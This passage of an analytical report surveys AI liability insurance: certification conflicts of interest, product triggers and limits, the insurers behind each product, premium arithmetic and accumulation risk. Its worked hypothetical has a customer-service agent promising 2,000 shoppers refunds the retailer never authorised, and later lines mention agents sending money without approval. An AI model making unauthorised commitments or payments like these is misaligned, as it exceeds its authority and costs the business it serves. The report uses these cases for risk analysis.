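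The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. His *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. But AIUC's own share of those losses may be small if Lloyd's underwriters carry the risk. Zeltser also notes that vendors choose their auditor and which agent to certify.

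In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, launched a combined review covering AIUC-1 and SOC 2, the AICPA's standard for a service company's general controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's involvement may improve the audits, but AIUC would still have an interest in selling insurance.

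### Who could claim for unauthorised refunds?

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A vendor supplies an AI customer-service agent to a retailer, and the agent tells 2,000 shoppers that they qualify for a €60 refund the retailer never authorised. Keeping these promises would cost €120,000. Shoppers might sue the retailer, as a passenger sued Air Canada, or the retailer might pay them voluntarily to protect its reputation. Either way, the retailer might then demand the money from the vendor.

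An asterisk marks an answer that depends on wording the seller has not made public.

| Product | Who could claim, and for what | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Relm NOVAAI | Vendor, for the retailer's claim against it | The retailer alleges an error or failure in the agent |
| Relm PONTAAI | Retailer, for shoppers' claims*; vendor, for the retailer's claim* | The claim fits one of Relm's listed causes, and other policies don't cover it |
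| Relm RESCAAI | Retailer, for investigation costs and some lost income, but probably not the refunds* | The vendor's AI failed |
| aiSure contractual, or Mosaic | Vendor, for what it owes the retailer under a guarantee | Wrong refund answers exceeded the guaranteed rate |
| aiSure own damages | Retailer, for refunds it paid* | Wrong answers exceeded the agreed rate and caused the loss |
| aiSure general liability | Retailer or vendor, for a lawsuit against it* | The lawsuit arises from the AI's error |
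| HSB | Neither | No claim is possible for a purely financial loss |
| Armilla | Retailer or vendor, for claims against it* | The agent underperformed, and this caused the claim |
| Vanguard AI | The same as Armilla, unless a cyber event was involved* | The agent's behaviour, not a cyber event, caused the loss |
| AIUC-backed policy | Vendor, for claims over incorrect information*; perhaps the retailer* | The insured agent gave the wrong answer |

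The table assumes that each company holds the policy in question. A retailer without its own insurance could still benefit from the vendor's, because the vendor would have money to pay the retailer's claim.

Insurance with a performance trigger can pay nothing in a case like this. Suppose the vendor guaranteed an error rate of at most 5% on refund questions. If the agent answered 100,000 of them, 2,000 wrong answers would be a rate of 2%, and aiSure would not pay. If the agent answered 20,000, the rate would be 10%, and the 1,000 errors above the guaranteed rate would be worth €60,000. Liability insurance has no such threshold, although the policyholder would usually bear the first part of a loss.

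If the retailer refunds shoppers before any of them complains, its liability insurer may say there was no claim to cover. Liability policies also commonly bar policyholders from paying without the insurer's consent. Even after a lawsuit, an insurer might argue that a refund returns the price of goods and is not damages. aiSure's own-damages version avoids these problems if its wording treats refunds as a financial loss.

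PONTAAI looks like a poor fit for the retailer. The shoppers would probably allege a broken promise or a misleading statement, and Relm's list of causes includes neither. But the vendor could present the retailer's demand as professional negligence, which is on the list.

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board uses a similar case, in which the agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The safeguards include approved payment tools, transaction limits and, optionally, human approval. These controls could stop the agent from sending money, but not from promising a refund in conversation. The requirements on hallucinations are more relevant to that failure. A retailer should check that the vendor tested the agent's answers about the retailer's actual refund policy, because changing the agent's instructions or source documents could make earlier results unreliable.

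The following table compares the products' scope as their sellers describe it.

| Product | Buyer | Trigger | Whose loss | Technical testing required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relm NOVAAI | AI developers and vendors | Mainly a claim or investigation over the product | Mainly third-party | Relm wants regular testing but has published no set test |
| Relm PONTAAI | Companies that build or use AI | A claim that other liability policies don't cover | Third-party | No set test published |
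| Relm RESCAAI | Companies that rely on another firm's AI | Failure or breach of that AI | First-party | No set test published |
| aiSure contractual, and Mosaic | AI vendors | Performance below an agreed standard | Third-party: the customer's loss under the guarantee | Review of the model and its performance data |
| aiSure own damages | Companies that use AI | Performance below an agreed standard | First-party | Review of the model and its performance data |
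| aiSure general liability | AI vendors and users | A lawsuit over the AI | Third-party | Review of the model and its performance data |
| HSB AI liability | Small and medium-sized businesses, through other insurers | A lawsuit over injury or damage from the use of AI | Third-party | None mentioned |
| Armilla liability, alone or in Vanguard AI | Companies that use or sell AI | A claim caused by AI underperformance; in Vanguard AI, also agent actions | Third-party | Armilla assesses AI risk but has published no set test |
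| AIUC-backed policy | Vendors of certified agents, and possibly their customers | Harm caused by an agent; exact trigger unpublished | Third-party; first-party cover unclear | AIUC-1 audit, adversarial tests and quarterly retests |

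## How much AI cover can a company buy, and what does it cost?

The largest limit any of these sellers has advertised is $50 million, and the others advertise about half that or less. The only public price information is a range, from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year, and nobody has published how much cover those premiums buy. Relm publishes neither a limit nor a price for its AI policies.

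### The highest advertised limits

The advertised limits are maximums, and they don't all measure the same thing. AIUC claimed at its launch that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. It is unclear whether that limit applies to each claim or to all claims together. Armilla (2026) raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. Its sales page, *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*, describes this as an aggregate limit, so a company that had already claimed $20 million would have $5 million left. Araullo's *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (2026) reports that Vanguard AI, the package Armilla sells with Chaucer, offers "$25 million or more" for AI claims and a separate $10 million for cyber claims.

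*Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* (Royal Gazette) gives Mosaic's limit as €15 million, while *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* (Souter, 2026) gives it as $15 million. Both can be right, because Mosaic offers a limit of 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. A Canadian-dollar policy therefore provides considerably less cover than one in euros.

| Product | Highest stated limit | Announced | What the limit applies to |
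|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic with aiSure | 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars | February 2026 | Losses from defined performance failures |
| Armilla | $25 million | January 2026 | All of one organisation's claims together |
| Vanguard AI | $25 million or more for AI, plus $10 million for cyber | February 2026 | All of one organisation's claims together, for AI |
| AIUC | $50 million | July 2025 | Losses under a policy; per claim or in total is unclear |
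| Relm's three AI policies | None published | – | – |

Relm Insurance gave no coverage limit when it launched its AI policies, and there is none on its general AI page or in its articles on NOVAAI and PONTAAI. A web search found no figure elsewhere. Brokers can presumably get one by asking for a quote.

The typical policy limit is probably much lower than the maximum, though none of these sellers has published an average. Higher limits cost more, so a small company may not want $25 million of cover, and an underwriter may refuse to offer that much for a poorly tested system.

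The maximums also don't show how much cover the whole market can provide, because that depends on how many policies each insurer will sell, which is not public. A company also can't assume that buying all the products would give it $90 million of cover for one loss. Mosaic's and Armilla's policies have different triggers, so many losses would fall under only one of them. The same underwriters may also back several of the products and refuse to take on more risk from a customer they already cover.

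These limits would cover many AI lawsuits but not the largest. Any of them would be enough for the iTutorGroup case described by Araullo, in which the tutoring company paid $365,000 because its recruitment software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Wolf River Electric's claim against Google, at $110 million or more, is over four times Armilla's limit. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which Ross (2026) cites as an example of how large AI claims can get, is 30 times AIUC's limit. Legal fees could reduce the available cover, since many liability policies count them towards the limit.

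### Who would pay the claim?

The insurer that issues a policy, known in the industry as the "paper", has to pay claims on it, even if another company sold it. The issuing insurer may then pass some or all of the cost to reinsurers.

Relm is a licensed insurer in Bermuda, so it can issue policies and carry the risk itself. Relm reported net admitted assets of $213 million in December 2025, which are the assets regulators allow an insurer to count, before subtracting what it owes. A single $25 million claim would equal about 12% of them, so Relm would probably need reinsurance to offer limits as high as Armilla's. It arranged reinsurance for its global portfolio in July 2023, before it launched the AI policies, but the public summary doesn't list the risks covered. Although Relm insures cryptocurrency businesses, it keeps its reserves mainly in conventional currencies and invests them in places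 such as short-term US Treasury bills, according to Relm Insurance's *Understanding RELM's Class IIGB License*.

The rating agency Demotech rates Relm "A, Exceptional", its third-highest grade, below two that it calls "Unsurpassed". According to Demotech's *Financial Stability Ratings® Definitions*, at least 97% of insurers with an A should still have more assets than liabilities 18 months after the rating. This is reassuring about Relm's finances, but a lawsuit over an AI system could easily last longer than 18 months. An A from Demotech is also not equivalent to an A from AM Best, a larger agency with its own scale.

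Some Relm customers get a policy from a different insurer. In the UK, Bridgehaven provides the capacity for Relm's products, under an arrangement that expressly includes AI (Relm Insurance, 2025). In the US, Relm's agency sells policies issued by an insurer rated A- by AM Best, which Relm did not name when it announced the agency. The agency is not the insurer, because its licences are to sell and broker insurance (Relm Insurance, *Limitation of Liability*).

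The unnamed US insurer could be Trisura Specialty, which had the same AM Best rating when it expanded a fronting agreement with Relm in January 2023. In a fronting agreement, one insurer issues the policy and another reinsures most or all of the risk. The customer relies on the issuing insurer's rating, and that insurer must still pay claims if the reinsurer fails. But Relm Insurance (2023) described the agreement as a way to insure US digital asset businesses and did not mention AI. Relm launched its AI policies two years later, so the announcement is not evidence that Trisura backs them.

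A company's location also affects whether it can buy from Relm. Ontario's financial regulator, FSRA, has warned consumers not to use Relm's Bermuda company because it has no licence in Ontario (*Exercise caution before using Relm Insurance Limited in Bermuda*).

Munich Re or one of its subsidiaries underwrites the aiSure policies that Munich Re sells directly. Mosaic and Munich Re have not published how they share the risk on their joint product.

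Armilla's customers rely on the underwriters behind it to pay claims. Armilla names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among them, while Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* lists Chaucer, Axis, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re. The lists may cover different dates or products, since Armilla also sells performance warranties. A customer should check which underwriters its policy names and what share of a claim each would pay.

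At launch, AIUC said only that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed its policies. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that Beazley issues them. Beazley's involvement matters more to a customer than the $15 million investors put into AIUC, because that sum could not pay a $50 million claim.

### What is known about premiums

The only premium figures come from The Information, which reported that standalone AI liability policies cost between a few hundred dollars and several hundred thousand dollars a year. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats that range and gives coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million. It names Munich Re, Armilla and the startup Corgi among the sellers, but not Relm.

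This range is little help in judging a quote because it doesn't match premiums to limits. A $300,000 premium would be 15% of a $2 million limit but 0.6% of a $50 million limit. The price would also depend on the customer's industry, its use of AI and the share of each loss it agreed to bear.

Relm has explained its pricing only in general terms. Christian Davies, its head of distribution and innovation, told Invezz in May 2026 that the company builds models from clients' data, draws on its own experience and looks at comparable risks in other industries (*Relm executive says insurers lack capacity for Bybit-scale crypto hacks*). "Unknown risks command higher premiums," he said. He was answering a question about space payloads and psychedelic therapy clinics, so his answer is only indirect evidence of how Relm prices AI cover. Davies also said that people, not AI tools, make Relm's underwriting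 decisions.

Relm's Claire Davey said in Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI and Insurance* that insurers' models for setting premiums and reserves were not designed for AI exposures. Inconsistent state laws in the US make pricing even harder.

To set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate how often losses will happen and how much each will cost. Munich Re has the best data on how often they happen, at least for models that make many similar decisions. For example, a fraud model that has scored a million transactions provides a lot of evidence about its error rate. In *Insuring AI*, Prosiegel told actuaries in 2023 that Munich Re's review of a model includes stress tests, monitoring plans, and how performance varies over time and between groups of cases.

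Past performance is less informative if conditions change. A bank might start using its fraud model in a new country, where customers spend differently (covariate shift), or criminals might change their methods so that old warning signs no longer indicate fraud (concept drift). Munich Re has to charge for the chance that either will push errors above the agreed threshold.

Armilla also evaluates systems before insuring them, and says it draws on more than 500 evaluations. AIUC assesses agents with its own audits and adversarial tests. These checks should reveal which agents fail more often, but they can't easily show how many failures will lead to lawsuits or how much courts will award. For example, an agent that often gives the wrong opening hours for a shop may cost very little.

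Testudo, a startup with Lloyd's backing, scans US litigation data to see where liability is arising. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross that it can quote a price within an hour. The quote depends on whose model the customer uses, what they use it for, and their wider business. Court records are better evidence of what claims cost, but they don't show how many companies used similar systems without being sued. Insurance Thought Leadership also considers Testudo's dataset thin.

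Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox sell ordinary technology errors and omissions policies with an AI endorsement and no AI-specific risk assessment, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. Skipping the assessment may make cover quicker to buy, but without it the insurer can't easily offer a lower price to a company with a safer system.

### How much does thin data affect the price?

Suppose an insurer sells a policy with a $10 million limit, and any loss uses up the whole limit. Expenses and profit take up 40% of the premium, leaving 60% for claims. If the chance of a loss is 1% a year, claims will average $100,000 a year, so the insurer must charge $100,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $167,000.

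| Chance of a full loss each year | Average yearly claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $83,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $167,000 |
| 3% | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The highest premium is six times the lowest, and a new insurer would struggle to tell which is right. If it sold 50 of these policies, each with a 0.5% annual risk of a claim, and losses were independent, it would have about a 78% chance of no claims in the first year. With a 3% risk, the chance would still be about 22%. A first year without claims therefore wouldn't rule out that the insurer was charging far too little.

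An insurer that charged $167,000 when the true risk was 3% would collect $100,000 for claims and pay out $300,000 on average. If the true risk was 0.5%, customers would pay twice the necessary price, and a competitor with better data could undercut the insurer. Technical testing helps both insurers and customers if it narrows this range.

### What if one fault affects every customer?

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one cause will lead to many claims. Suppose the insurer sells 100 of the $10 million policies at $167,000 each. It collects $16.7 million a year, of which $10 million is available for claims, enough for the one loss it expects in an average year. If the losses are independent, it would have six or more in the same year less than once in 1,000 years.

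Now suppose that all 100 customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it causes a full loss for every one of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, so the calculation above gives the same premium. But in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $1 billion, or 100 times the average annual cost. It would need far more capital or reinsurance to cover that, which would cost extra.

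A fault would rarely cost every customer its full limit, because companies use models for different purposes, install updates at different times and have different safeguards. But even a fault that hit a fifth of the customers would cost $200 million. Baiju Devani, Armilla's chief technology officer, told Araullo that AI will cause a systemic event and that only the timing is uncertain.

Insurers can limit this danger by capping how much they insure on any one model. Testudo already asks which model a customer relies on, so it should be able to track its total exposure to each developer. Prosiegel noted that AI insurers could also diversify their risk, which is easier when customers build separate models for separate tasks than when many of them put a chatbot on top of the same commercial model.

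A shared fault affects how random losses are and how large the maximum loss could be, two of the nine factors that the Geneva Association (2026) uses to assess whether a risk is insurable. Davies made a related point about the theft of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, saying that insurers won't offer "billions in limits" when the risk is high and premiums wouldn't support it.

### Are companies buying it, and who else is selling?

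Armilla's sales page cites an October 2025 Geneva Association survey in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers indicated a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Interest was strongest among medium-to-large firms and in technology and finance. By country, it was highest in the US and China, lower in the UK, and lowest in Japan, Germany and France.

More than half of the respondents worried that generative AI would make them more vulnerable to hacking, data breaches or malicious attacks, according to the Geneva Association. Liability to customers or partners came second, and disruption to operations third. Cyber insurance may already cover the first risk, so a company that wants "AI insurance" for that reason may not need a separate liability policy.

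AI also rose more than any other risk in the 2026 Allianz Risk Barometer, an annual survey of risk specialists' main concerns. Neither survey measures how often AI causes losses or how large those losses are, so insurers can't use them to fill the gaps in their pricing data.

Companies may also say they need AI cover without buying it. Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to help underwriters price AI risk, said in a November 2026 interview that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Some may believe their existing insurance is enough, and others may have found the cover too expensive or never been offered it.

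The companies most eager to buy AI cover may also be the riskiest, a problem insurers call adverse selection. The Geneva Association found more interest among firms that use generative AI extensively or have already had serious incidents. In the earlier example, the $167,000 premium would be too low if the average company had a 1% chance of a loss but the companies that bought cover had a 3% chance. Raising the premium would drive away the safer customers first, unless the insurer could identify them and charge them less.

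More sellers are entering the market anyway:

- **Testudo** recently expanded its Lloyd's backing with capacity from Atrium and QBE, and can now insure each customer for up to $9.25 million, according to the website Agent Insured. No stronger source for that limit turned up.
- **Cowbell**, a cyber insurance company, will sell a standalone policy to US businesses that use AI agents from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that it will combine first-party and third-party cover. The policy could pay for money that an agent sends without approval, or for usage charges when an agent gets stuck in a loop. The announcement included no limit or price.
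- **Harbor**, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and put its own money behind the remaining risk. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

Harbor's $10 million is investment in the company, not a coverage limit or a price. That money also has to pay for staff and software, so Harbor could not safely promise large payouts without an insurer or reinsurer to back it. New brands do not always add capital to the market. Testudo and Armilla compete for customers, but both depend on Lloyd's underwriters, who can reduce the cover available through either company if AI losses are worse than expected.
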